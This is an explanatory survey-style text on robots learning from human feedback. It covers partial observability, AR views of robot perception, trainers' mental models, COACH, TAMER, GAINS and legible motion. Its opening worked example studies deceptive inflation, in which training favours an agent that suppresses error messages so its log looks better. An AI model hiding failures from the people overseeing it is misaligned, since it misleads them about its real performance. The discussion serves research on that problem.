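In the worked example, a software agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second program. The person sees only a log. The agent can run the second installation normally or with error messages switched off. Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time, hiding a failure carries a penalty of 1, and a person who sees no message about the second program thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried to install it.

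| What happens after the driver is installed | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| The second installation succeeds | 11 | 11 |
| It fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| It fails and the log shows nothing | −5 | −2 |
| The agent never tries it | 1 | −2 |

The last two outcomes produce the same log, so both appear to be worth ½(−5) + ½(1) = −2. The values of the two policies are then:

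- Showing errors: the true value is ½(11) + ½(−4) = 3.5, and the apparent value is the same.
- Hiding errors: the true value is ½(11) + ½(−5) = 3.0, but the apparent value is ½(11) + ½(−2) = 4.5.

Training therefore selects the policy that hides errors, although that policy is worth less. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The person overestimates this policy by more than they would the best one, which raises its apparent value. With these numbers, training would favour showing errors only if the person were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

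A person's suspicion can also lead training to select a worse policy. If the second installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1. But to someone who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping appears to be worth −4.4. A visible attempt is worth −2.5 and appears to be, so training selects it even though it will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when an agent gives up real value so that the person does not underestimate its performance. A table-clearing arm might do something similar if it held every glass up to the camera to prove that it had a grip. Lang and colleagues prove that, when observations are deterministic, a policy that appears best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with an optimal policy.

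One possible remedy is to include the person's limited view in the learning algorithm. In four tests with simulated evaluators, this produced the best policy three times, though the researchers attributed one of those results to luck. It failed on the example in the table because a successful installation looks the same whether or not error messages were switched off, so the feedback cannot show how much the person values each kind of success. The mismatch would disappear if the person knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned about it perfectly, since they could then work out its value without watching. Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic, but it shows why knowing how a robot behaves can partly make up for not seeing it.

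The algorithm also needs an estimate of what the person believes, which is difficult to get in general. A physical robot can at least estimate what the person can see. Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues (2006), in *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations*, did this with Leonardo, a humanoid at MIT. A teacher wanted Leonardo to learn to turn on all the buttons on a table, but barriers hid two of the four from the teacher. The software kept two records of the buttons, one based on all of Leonardo's sensor data and the other based only on data about objects within the teacher's line of sight.

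After the teacher had turned on the two visible buttons, the record from the teacher's side suggested that the task was "turn on every button", while the record from Leonardo's side suggested "turn on the buttons we can both see". Leonardo pointed to a hidden button, and the teacher removed the barrier and confirmed that the button was part of the task. This was a single demonstration with four buttons, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it would work with untrained teachers.

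### Which mismatches does simulation remove?

In a simulator, one program can move the objects, supply the learner's state and draw the picture. Nexi's two main mismatches, the late movement and the lost artifact, would therefore disappear.

The grasping illusion occurred even in simulation because the camera angle caused it. A simulated robot's state can also leave out something visible on the screen, just as Nexi's state left out its speed. People still react late, and they can misjudge what the robot will do next or what it has learned.

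Perception problems can also go unnoticed when a robot is trained on simulated images, until it enters a real room. In *iTeach*, Jaykumar P, Salvato and colleagues (2024) tested a vision model trained on synthetic tabletop scenes to pick out individual objects. It scored between 76 and 87 out of 100 on three standard benchmarks but only 26.1 on cluttered real scenes, where it missed some objects and merged others. Someone who had seen only the benchmark results would badly overestimate what the robot could see.

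### Showing the trainer what the robot perceives

People often assume that a robot sees as widely as they do. Human vision spans more than 180 degrees, but the camera on Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, covers only 54.4 degrees. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to build a model aeroplane with parts and tools from a table in front of Pepper, and to judge whether Pepper could see each item. An augmented reality headset, which draws virtual objects over the real scene, marked the limits of Pepper's view in four ways.

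With no marker, 66% of judgements were correct. Small blocks beside the robot's eyes raised this only to 71%, while virtual eye sockets deep enough to match the camera's angle raised it to 85%. Blocks on the table at the edges of the visible area worked best, at 95%. Average confidence was about the same in every condition, which suggests that people had little sense of how often they were wrong without a marker. The 95% comes from about 20 people who made one judgement each, always after trying the other views, so practice may have contributed.

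A fourth design shows that a display can create a new mismatch. Panels ran from the sides of Pepper's head to the table to block off what it could not see. Some people mistook the panels for beams of vision and concluded that Pepper could see only the objects inside them, when it could actually see only the objects outside them. This design scored 81%.

Knowing what a robot perceives doesn't necessarily help people understand or predict its behaviour. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026) compared augmented reality with a mobile display. With augmented reality, 13 of 15 people knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of 15 with the mobile display. The other two questions about perceiving the robot showed no significant difference, and the benefit did not extend to understanding the situation or anticipating what would come next.

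A display can also let people correct the robot's perception. In *iTeach*, a headset draws the robot's object outlines over the real scene. If two mugs share one outline, the wearer moves them apart while the robot records video, then labels the final frame by looking at each object and speaking. The software applies those labels to the earlier frames. After training on three scenes, the vision model's score on clutter rose from 26.1 to 68.4, and it peaked at 80.7. With the improved model, a robot completed 72 of 100 pick-and-place attempts, compared with 65 before. The clutter scores come from only three test scenes, and a separate study with 12 people tested only how well they could label objects.

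If the table-clearing arm's software has classed a full glass as empty, relabelling the glass would correct the classification, which feedback of −1 cannot do.

Headsets also help people who operate robots remotely. In *Happily Error After* (2023), Wozniak, Stower and colleagues had 56 people correct a robot arm's object-detection errors, and they learned to work with the arm faster in virtual reality than on a screen. In *Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks* (2025), Kumar, Simangunsong and colleagues had 21 people use an arm to sort scattered cubes. They were fastest when a virtual robot appeared on the real table in front of them, and slower when everything was virtual or when they used plain camera video. Both headset displays outlined the area that the arm's camera could see, so the outline cannot explain why people were faster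 in mixed reality than in virtual reality.

None of these display studies trained a robot with approval and disapproval. They give good reason to think that a trainer with such a display would know more about what the robot perceives, but they don't measure how much better the resulting policy would be.

### Should the trainer see less or more?

The maze experiment supports restricting people to the robot's view during demonstrations when the robot senses less than they do, but this restriction makes the work harder for them. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (Tornberg, Torck and colleagues, 2026) compared displays for steering a robot through several rooms to pick up objects. Operators reported less mental demand, effort and frustration when the robot's data appeared over their real surroundings than when the data replaced those surroundings.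 Workload was lowest when operators could switch between views.

A restricted view would keep each feedback label consistent with the state that the software records. If Nexi's trainer had watched a map of that state, he would have seen Nexi drive towards the artifact's recorded position and pressed +1, which is the right label for that state. But a restricted view also hides the robot's errors. A trainer who saw only the words "empty glass" would approve of a fast, careless carry and never learn why the wine spilled. Drawing the robot's perception over the real scene is therefore better when someone can fix the error, by relabelling the glass or bringing the artifact back into range. If the sensors cannot detect the difference, a restricted view at least keeps the trainer from rewarding distinctions that the robot cannot learn.

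A trainer who sees less than the robot needs a wider view, which could come from a second camera, depth lines or a table without barriers. The extra information helps only if the robot's state also includes it. A second camera might show the trainer a wet patch on the kitchen floor, but if nothing in the robot's state represents water, every −1 for driving through the patch will also count against driving on dry floor.

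## What do people infer from watching a robot learn?

A trainer cannot see a robot's policy or reward model, even when they can see everything the robot senses, so they have to guess from its movements what it has learned and how it uses feedback. These guesses make up the trainer's mental model of the robot, and trainers change their feedback to fit that model.

### Teaching a simulated robot to bake a cake

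*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reports how 18 people taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. She learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each of the game's states, of which there are about 10,000.

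Trainers could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time by dragging the mouse. If they clicked on an object first, the reward was supposed to be about that object, but the software treated all rewards alike. All but one trainer succeeded.

The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people used them to guide Sophie. For eight trainers, fewer than half of the object rewards were about the object Sophie had last used. Most trainers also rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, and the software treated this hint as a reward for whatever Sophie had just done.

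On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so her progress doesn't explain this preference. They may have wanted to encourage her. They may also have given up on punishment, because a Q-learning agent does not visibly react to a single negative reward and so appears to ignore it.

The number of rewards trainers gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to fall as the novelty wore off. In interviews, trainers said they had come to realise their feedback was helping, even though Sophie did not respond at once. Many described her as learning in stages. This matched what they saw, because the results of Q-learning showed only when Sophie started again after a failure. Trainers also noticed that object rewards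 had no special effect, and many stopped using them.

People can work out a good deal about a learning algorithm by watching it, but they may do so too late. Q-learning benefits most from early rewards, but these trainers gave more rewards once they had evidence that rewards worked. Thomaz and colleagues concluded that the learner should reveal more of its internal state, and planned a version in which Sophie would look back and forth between objects when unsure. The explanation for the rise in feedback comes from interviews. The trainers also had more experience of machine learning than most people, so others might take longer to understand Sophie.

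### Judging progress and guessing at mechanisms

During live teaching, the trainer's beliefs and the robot's behaviour affect each other, which makes it hard to isolate what the trainer understands. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by showing people recordings. In the main study, 34 people watched clips of a simulated cleaning robot and a simulated arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. The clips came from early, middle and late in training, and participants estimated how much of the task each robot had learned.

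The estimates rose steadily. Viewers thought the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the arm was learning faster later on, which matched the robots' reward totals.

Viewers were less accurate about how the robots learned. The cleaning robot's software kept a table with a value for each move on each tile, but one viewer thought the robot had divided the room into four quadrants and worked through them in order. In nine earlier interviews, one person inferred that an agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Only eight of 1,105 statements explicitly mentioned machine learning mechanisms, even though everyone in the main study had just read an introduction to reinforcement learning.

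These errors matter for feedback because a trainer who thinks the robot has a map of the room may see no need to correct it in a corner it has never entered. Hilpert and colleagues did not test this, since nobody in their study taught a robot. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) argue that the feedback people give in live sessions is partly a workaround, because they abandon their preferred strategies when the robot does not learn as they expect.

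### Feedback that depends on what the robot usually does

TAMER assumes that a trainer has a fixed opinion of each action in each state. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog. Online participants were asked to train the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, they set a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (praise).

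The dog's behaviour was scripted. On its first two walks, some participants saw it cut across the green squares, some saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and some saw it take the best route. On the third walk, it always took the roundabout route. The first step of that walk was therefore the same for everyone, but it was an improvement for the first group, no change for the second, and a decline for the third.

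The average feedback for that step was +9.8 when the dog had improved, −18.3 when it had stayed the same and −10.8 when it had got worse. Only the improved group differed significantly from the others. People therefore praised or punished the same action in the same state depending on what the dog had done before.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is closer to an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the robot's usual behaviour:

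A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected total if the robot follows the policy in state s as well. V(s) equals the average of Q(s, a) over the actions, weighted by each action's probability under the policy.

Suppose the table-clearing arm is holding a full glass and can carry it at three speeds. Fast carrying usually spills the wine and is worth 0, medium is worth 4 and slow is worth 10. The advantage of each speed changes as the arm learns:

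| Speed | Q | Beginner: 80% fast, 10% medium, 10% slow | Halfway: 20% fast, 50% medium, 30% slow | Finished: always slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | −1.4 | −5 | −10 |
| Medium | 4 | +2.6 | −1 | −6 |
| Slow | 10 | +8.6 | +5 | 0 |

For the beginner, V is 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.4, so a medium carry has an advantage of 4 − 1.4 = 2.6 and earns praise. Once the arm always carries slowly, V is 10 and the same medium carry has an advantage of 4 − 10 = −6. A slow carry earns a lot of praise at first but none at the end, because it is no longer an improvement.

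MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers learn to reward a mediocre action while it is still an improvement, punish it later, give stronger feedback for bigger changes, and let praise fade as the animal masters the task. Letting praise fade also saves the trainer the effort of continuing to reward what the animal already does well.

The advantage does not fit the results of the dog experiment perfectly. If a dog always takes the roundabout route, taking it again has an advantage of 0, yet participants punished the dog for it. They also did not punish the dog that had got worse any more heavily than the dog that had stayed the same. People may compare an action with the best available one as well as with the learner's habits.

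### A learning rule for this kind of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built a method called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Unlike TAMER, it has no reward model and uses feedback to adjust the policy directly. If π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and f is the feedback, the update is

θ ← θ + α · (f / π(s, a)) · ∇π(s, a).

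Moving θ along the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely, and α is the step size. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction and negative feedback moves it the other way. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps the policy from favoring common actions merely because they receive feedback more often. A softmax policy uses a standard formula to turn scores into probabilities. With such a policy and an α of 0.5, a single +1 for a slow carry raises the beginner's probability of carrying slowly from 10% to about 20%. Feedback of 0 changes nothing, so a trainer can stop praising a mastered action without making it less likely.

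If the feedback equals the advantage on average, repeated updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve. But calculating the advantage requires knowing the robot's policy, which in practice the trainer can only estimate from the robot's actions. The method's justification therefore depends partly on transparency.

A trainer's outdated mental model of the robot is more harmful when the remote offers only approval and disapproval than when it accepts a range of numbers. With numbers, the trainer can subtract any baseline from Q, as long as it is the same for every action in that state. A trainer who still thinks of a skilled arm as a beginner would give +2.6 for a medium carry and +8.6 for a slow one. Both numbers are too high, but the gap of 6 between them is right, so on average the updates still favour the slow carry. With a single +1 button, the trainer would press it for both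 carries and the gap would disappear.

### COACH and TAMER on the same robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose whether to move forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 by pressing buttons on a game controller, and could not see the camera's processed image.

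To allow for reaction time, the software applied each press to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, and to earlier actions with decreasing weight. The weight halved roughly every half second for +1 and −1, but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so the trainer could use +4 to reward a whole sequence at once.

The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes:

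- approach a pink ball when it is far away and back off when it is near
- back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder
- drive to the cylinder.

To teach the last behaviour, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot drove there without the ball. TAMER, with the same image features, learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, and it tended to forget earlier lessons.

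A learner that treats each reward as a fixed label can get worse when the trainer praises it. MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in a robot running TAMER. They trained it to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick presses that added up to a large reward, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it with one press, it drove forward.

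Suppose, for example, that the model predicts a reward of 2.4 for staying and 2.0 for driving forward. The robot stays, and the trainer gives a single +1, meaning "still good". Because +1 is less than the model predicted, an update with a step size of 0.3 lowers the prediction for staying to 2.4 + 0.3 × (1 − 2.4) = 1.98, just below the prediction for driving. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely.

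In a simulated comparison, the better method depended on the kind of feedback. When the simulated trainer gave each action a fixed score, both methods did well, and TAMER did slightly better. When the feedback was the advantage, COACH did best, and TAMER failed to improve within 100 episodes in 29% of runs. But the test used a simplified TAMER that added each reward to a running total instead of correcting a prediction, so the original method might fail more or less often.

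In the robot demonstrations, one of the researchers trained the robot, deliberately letting praise fade and varying its strength, as COACH requires. The demonstrations show that the method can work on a physical robot with a skilled trainer, but not that most people would do better with COACH than with TAMER. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH and kept its assumption about the advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* applies the same reasoning to automatic training signals that depend on the learner's current ability.

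### When the robot updates and when the teacher notices

If feedback depends on what the trainer thinks the robot does now, it matters when the trainer can see that the robot has changed. Dallas and colleagues propose a scale for how closely a robot's learning is coupled to the teaching, with four main levels:

- No coupling: the robot never updates from the interaction.
- Singular coupling: it updates once, usually after the session has ended.
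- Iterative coupling: it updates at intervals, such as after each attempt or subtask.
- Step coupling: it updates continuously.

Hybrid levels cover robots with more than one learning process. For example, a robot might adjust its grip continuously but revise its route only at the end of the day.

Researchers place each system on the scale twice, once by when its software updates and once by when the teacher first sees a sign of it. The two placements can differ a lot. Sophie updated at every step, but trainers saw improvement only after a restart. A TAMER robot can also update without any visible change, as long as the action it was already choosing still has the highest predicted human reward.

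Robots that do not learn can also seem to. Dallas and colleagues found studies in which scripted movements, gaze and prompt responses gave this impression. Teachers exaggerated their actions, changed their demonstrations and adjusted their timing to help a robot that would behave the same way whatever they did. In one study, gaze alone gave the impression of continuous learning. The COACH experiment relied on the same tendency, since participants adjusted their feedback to a dog whose behaviour was scripted in advance.

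A misleading appearance can sometimes improve teaching. In another study, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, although it learned only at the end. Its teachers considered variety more important than did teachers whose robot stayed in place, and they gave it more varied data. But a robot that looks as if it is learning can also lead teachers to overestimate what it knows and waste effort on it.

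Showing the real learning process helps teachers understand the robot better, but it also gives them more work. This happened with robots that learned in visible stages, for instance from demonstrations and then from questions. When one robot combined a fast and a slow learning process out of sight, its teachers experienced them as a single loop. This was easier for them, but they learned less about how the robot worked.

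Dallas and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are preliminary. They selected 20 papers from the 195 references in one survey, Baraka and colleagues' *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, and did not attempt a systematic review. Several of their conclusions rest on two or three studies that differed in robot, task and type of feedback. The review offers good examples of the illusion of learning, but it cannot show how common it is.

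### When a robot does better by staying opaque

Revealing its abilities through its actions can also have drawbacks for a robot. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studies a person and a robot who share a goal. The person does not know whether the robot is "capable" and can reach any block, or "confused" and can reach only the nearer ones. The paper defines a robot as opaque if the person ends up with the same beliefs whichever type it is.

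In the simplest example, the team moves along a line from 0 to 2 and has five turns. It earns 1 point for finishing at the near block, at 0, and 2 points for finishing at the far block, at 2. The team starts at 0.6, and the person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. Always heading for the far block is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points on average, because only a capable robot can help the team get there in time. Heading for the near block earns 1 point for certain. The best policy is for both types of robot to head for the near block, so the person learns nothing about whether the robot is capable.

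The result depends on how quickly the person learns. In each turn, the person can move the team by 0.2 and the robot can move it by 0.1. If the person could identify the robot from a single move, the team could start towards the far block and still have time to turn back if the robot was confused. The team would then average 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the robot would do better by revealing its type. But the person in the example changes their mind gradually. In simulations, Sagheb and colleagues found that opacity was more often the best policy when interactions were short and people learned slowly.

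The researchers then compared opaque robots with transparent ones, which received a bonus for revealing their type. In an online driving task with three moves, 30 people scored higher overall with the opaque partner. In a second study, 13 people took turns with a robot arm to build towers of six blocks. They identified the robot's type correctly 75% of the time with the transparent arm and 48% of the time, about chance, with the opaque one, but they scored higher with the opaque arm. They had no clear preference for either.

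Part of the explanation may be that the team scored points when both partners chose the same block. The opaque arm chose the same way whatever its type, so people could more easily predict its next move and match it, even though they knew less about its abilities.

None of these robots learned from feedback. A trainer usually works with a robot for much longer than six blocks and uses what they learn about it in every later press, and both conditions favour transparency. The drawback also came from using task moves to communicate, whereas an alarm like Nexi's gives information without moving the robot off course.

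### Learning from inconsistent interventions

Even a trainer who understands the robot may respond differently to the same event. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people rated agents in three games and often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different moments. Some of this variation could reflect changing expectations, as COACH would predict, but that would not explain any variation in ratings of a recording that never changes.

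In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two robot operators watched 100 videos of failed manipulation attempts, five times each, and marked when they would have intervened. For both operators, the timing of more than half of the interventions varied by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% varied by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for a robot that makes ten decisions a second to make over 30.

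The learning method gives the robot +10 for success and −1 for the step just before an intervention. If people intervene at different moments in similar situations, the same action is penalized sometimes but not always. Most methods average these results into one number, but GAINS estimates the whole range of possible returns. It then samples several actions and picks the one with the highest returns at the low end of its range.

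Suppose one way of pushing a plug into a socket has led to returns of 5, 6, 6 and 7, and another to 1, 5, 10 and 10. The second has the higher average, 6.5 against 6. But the lower half of its returns averages 3, compared with 5.5 for the first, so GAINS would choose the first.

On two physical robots, one picking up a spoon and the other inserting a USB plug, GAINS reached a success rate above 90% after 35 to 60 minutes of training. Episodes in which a person intervened counted as failures. In simulation, it clearly beat the other methods at arranging boxes and straightening a rope. On two easier tasks, an older method that imitates corrective actions did about as well.

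The simulated results should be read with some caution. People chose when to intervene, but a trained program supplied the corrective movements. For the two tasks where GAINS clearly did best, Zhang and colleagues had trained that program with GAINS, which may have given their method an advantage. They also tested the method with one part removed at a time. Success fell most, by 30.7%, when they changed how the software handles large rewards, and fell by 13.4% when they removed the cautious choice of actions. No test varied how inconsistent the people were, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from tolerating inconsistency.

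GAINS is also less suited to errors that always go in the same direction, such as those from Nexi's lag, because an estimate of the range of returns does not reveal them.

### Teaching people how a robot uses reward

In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) taught people what the algorithm needs instead of adapting the algorithm to people. Twenty beginners used a slider to score movements of a small robot arm. Each score applied to a picture of the arm's position and a proposed movement. The robot learned a skill from just eight scores.

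The correct scores were not obvious. For the first skill, reaching a point, the ideal reward was

reward = −0.01 × (distance² + movement²),

with both lengths in millimetres. If the arm is 30 millimetres from the target, a jump straight to it scores −0.01 × (900 + 900) = −18. A 5-millimetre movement in the wrong direction scores −0.01 × (900 + 25) = −9.25, which is better. The formula discourages large, abrupt movements and ignores direction, because the robot's algorithm adds up future rewards and so works out for itself that moving away leads to worse positions. Someone who judges a movement by its consequences, as TAMER requires, would give this robot misleading scores.

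All participants first taught the robot two skills, reaching a point and reaching a line. They then practised scoring movements for the first skill in five stages, which covered distance, direction and size of movement before mixing them. Only a randomly chosen half saw the ideal score next to their own during practice. Finally, everyone taught both skills again without help.

For the first skill, guided participants reduced the error in their scores by 83%, and the robot's path error fell by 89%. Participants who practised without guidance did not improve significantly. For the second skill, which nobody had practised, guided participants reduced their scoring error by 64%. The robot's path error fell by 70%, but not significantly (p = 0.27), although Sun and colleagues present this as an improvement in their summary. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people can apply what they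 learn about scoring to a new skill, but does not yet show that robots learn new skills better as a result.

Another ten people learned to teach by demonstrating the correct movements instead of giving rewards. Their robots followed the ideal path more closely than the reward-trained robots for up to about 2.8 seconds on the first skill and 0.7 seconds on the second. Over longer periods, the reward-trained robots did better.

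This kind of training requires at least one skill for which the designers already know the right scores. It also corrects only the trainer's mental model of how the robot uses a reward. Participants scored still pictures that showed the position and movement exactly as the software recorded them, so they never had to deal with a delayed movement or an object the robot had lost track of.

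## Can a robot show its next action before taking it?

Sun and colleagues asked people to score movements that a robot arm had only proposed. The trainer of a working robot usually sees a movement only after it has started, when the robot may already be tipping over a glass. A trainer who knows the next action can object before the robot does any harm, and the robot doesn't lose time returning to its earlier position.

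Knox and colleagues argued in their 2012 paper on the Nexi prototype that a robot can learn to avoid an accident from objections to its plans, without having the accident first.

### Nexi's spoken plans

The prototype ran the usual TAMER process for actions and a parallel one for plans:

1. While Nexi carries out one action, the software predicts the state that will follow and plans an action for it.
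2. Nexi speaks the name of the planned action, such as "left".
3. The trainer has four buttons. Two judge what Nexi is doing, and two judge the plan.
4. The software keeps a separate window of recent plans and uses its ordinary credit assignment method to match each plan reward to them.
5. It stores the predicted next state, the planned action and the credited reward as a training example, in the same collection as the examples from real actions.

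Suppose Nexi is rolling forward and says "left" when the trainer wants it to turn right. The trainer presses −1 for the plan. If this lowers the prediction for turning left by enough before the forward step ends, Nexi will choose another action. The trainer has to be quick, because a forward step lasted only 1.5 seconds in the later case study. Even if the press comes too late to stop the turn, the separate button keeps the −1 from counting against rolling forward.

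The method depends on the software predicting the next state correctly. If the trainer is about to move the artifact, they will judge the plan with that move in mind, but the software will not have predicted it and will assign the reward to the wrong state.

Knox and colleagues expected experiments to show a powerful improvement over ordinary TAMER, but their 2012 paper reports no comparison. The remote in their 2013 case study had no buttons for judging plans. The best support for the idea is that people already try to give feedback on planned actions. Thomaz and colleagues found that trainers rewarded objects that Sophie had not yet used.

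A spoken plan is separate from the movement it describes, but in nature communication and action often overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of a stalking cat that freezes low to the ground before it pounces, which shows an observer what it intends to do and keeps it hidden from its prey. They planned to replace Nexi's announcements with movements of the eyes, head and torso.

### Legible and predictable motion

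A robot arm can also reveal its goal through the shape of its path. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled an observer who expects the robot to move efficiently. When the arm has moved from its start S to a point Q, the observer assigns each possible goal G a probability of

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[C + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]).

P(G) is the probability the observer gives to goal G before the arm moves, and C is the cost of the path so far. V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip from S to G. The bracket is therefore the effort the arm has wasted if G is its goal, and the observer favours goals for which this is small.

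Suppose a glass and a plate stand 8 centimetres apart, both 40 centimetres in front of the gripper, and cost is simply distance in centimetres. The gripper starts midway between them and heads for the glass. On a straight path, when it is 10 centimetres forward it is only 1 centimetre to the glass's side. It then has 30.15 centimetres left to the glass and 30.41 to the plate, so

P(glass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.26)) ≈ 57%.

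If the gripper swings 6 centimetres to that side over the same forward distance, the remaining distances are 30.07 and 31.62 centimetres, and P(glass) rises to about 83%. The whole path is only 1.5 centimetres longer.

A path's legibility is the average probability that the observer gives the true goal during the movement, with early moments counting more. Predictability involves the opposite inference, from a known goal to the path, and the observer expects each path with a probability proportional to exp(−C). The straight path is the most predictable, and the bent path in the example is only about a fifth as probable. Dragan and colleagues' experiments supported their prediction that a path can be more legible and less predictable at the same time.

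The formula alone would encourage ever larger detours. Swinging the gripper out by 20 centimetres would raise P(glass) to 99%, but it might leave a real person unsure what the arm was doing. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far a path could depart from the expected one. In tests with novices, exaggeration within the limit made motion significantly more legible. Beyond the limit, the path confused people and made them significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

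In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also tested both kinds of motion in a physical task that people shared with a robot. The results suggest that these motions improve performance, trust and comfort.

### When the robot has no definite goal

These methods exaggerate motion towards a goal, but a learning robot may not have one. TAMER only ranks the actions available in each state. At the start of training, when every prediction is 0, an arm that swung decisively towards the glass would suggest a purpose the software does not have.

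Exaggeration also changes the behaviour the trainer is judging. Suppose the trainer wants the arm to pick up the glass but dislikes the detour, and presses −1. If the software records the action only as "reach for the glass", it learns that reaching was wrong. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer natural robot movements and that the way a robot moves affects when they intervene. A path designed to inform the trainer could therefore prompt corrections unrelated to the goal.

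People may not expect a robot to take the most efficient path. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes learning their expectations from demonstrations and corrections. The software estimates how likely people are to demonstrate each path, then multiplies that by the probability that they would let the robot follow it without intervening. For example, if 70% of demonstrations are straight and 30% bent, and people let 90% of straight attempts and 40% of bent ones continue, the products are 0.63 and 0.12. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the straight path an 84% probability of being the one people expect. This works only if the people were paying attention, since a distracted supervisor also lets bad paths continue.

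In shared control, the robot does have a goal to reveal, but it is a guess about what the person wants. The person steers an arm with a joystick while the software infers which object they are trying to reach and helps them get there. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, made the arm's assistance reveal this guess. They score each possible movement a by

L(a) = log π(a | s, θ*) − log max π(a | s, θ), with the maximum taken over all goals θ except θ*.

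Here θ* is the guessed goal, and π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a person heading for θ would make movement a in state s. The software chooses the movement that best combines this score with closeness to the guessed goal. It can do this at every step, so it doesn't have to plan a whole path that the person's next command might disrupt.

In a simulation, 20 people steered a robot towards one of two nearby objects. Halfway through, the software paused and asked whether the robot had understood them and which object it had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they felt understood in 38% of trials and named the inferred object correctly in 54%, about as often as by guessing. With legible assistance, which moderately exaggerated the robot's motion to make its goal clearer, both figures were 96%. Stronger exaggeration raised both to 99%, but people did not rate the collaboration any higher,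 and some found the robot too assertive.

Another 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick input by 27% but increased the average trial time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues did not stop the real arm to ask questions, so the only direct evidence that people could identify the guess comes from the simulation.

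The software also gives the robot more control as it becomes more confident and the arm gets closer to the object. The person's share of control starts at 60% and can fall to 20%. An unsure robot therefore leaves most of the steering to the person, but takes over completely if they let go of the joystick. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. They acknowledge that legible motion would make a wrong guess more obvious, but that the robot's extra control could make it harder to override.

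### Learning from someone who can see the robot's guess

People's commands carry different information when they know what the robot has inferred. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) displayed the probability of each possible goal as a percentage. In an online study with 25 people and a study in which 10 people steered a real robot arm, participants gave fewer commands when they could see the percentages. The researchers concluded that people leave the robot alone when it is right and intervene more when it is wrong. Their reported totals support the first claim more clearly than the second.

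They then changed how the robot learns from commands. Their model supposes that people prefer movements with a low cost. For someone who wants goal θ, the cost of a command a is normally

cost = d(s + a, θ) − d(s, θ) + |a|,

where d is the distance to the goal and |a| is the effort. When the robot displays its guess, the cost becomes

cost = d(s + a, θ) − d(s, θ) + b(θ)|a|,

where b(θ) is the probability displayed for θ. Effort now costs more when the robot already favours the person's goal, because the person could simply let go. After each command, the software multiplies b(θ) by exp(−β · cost) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant β sets how strongly one command counts.

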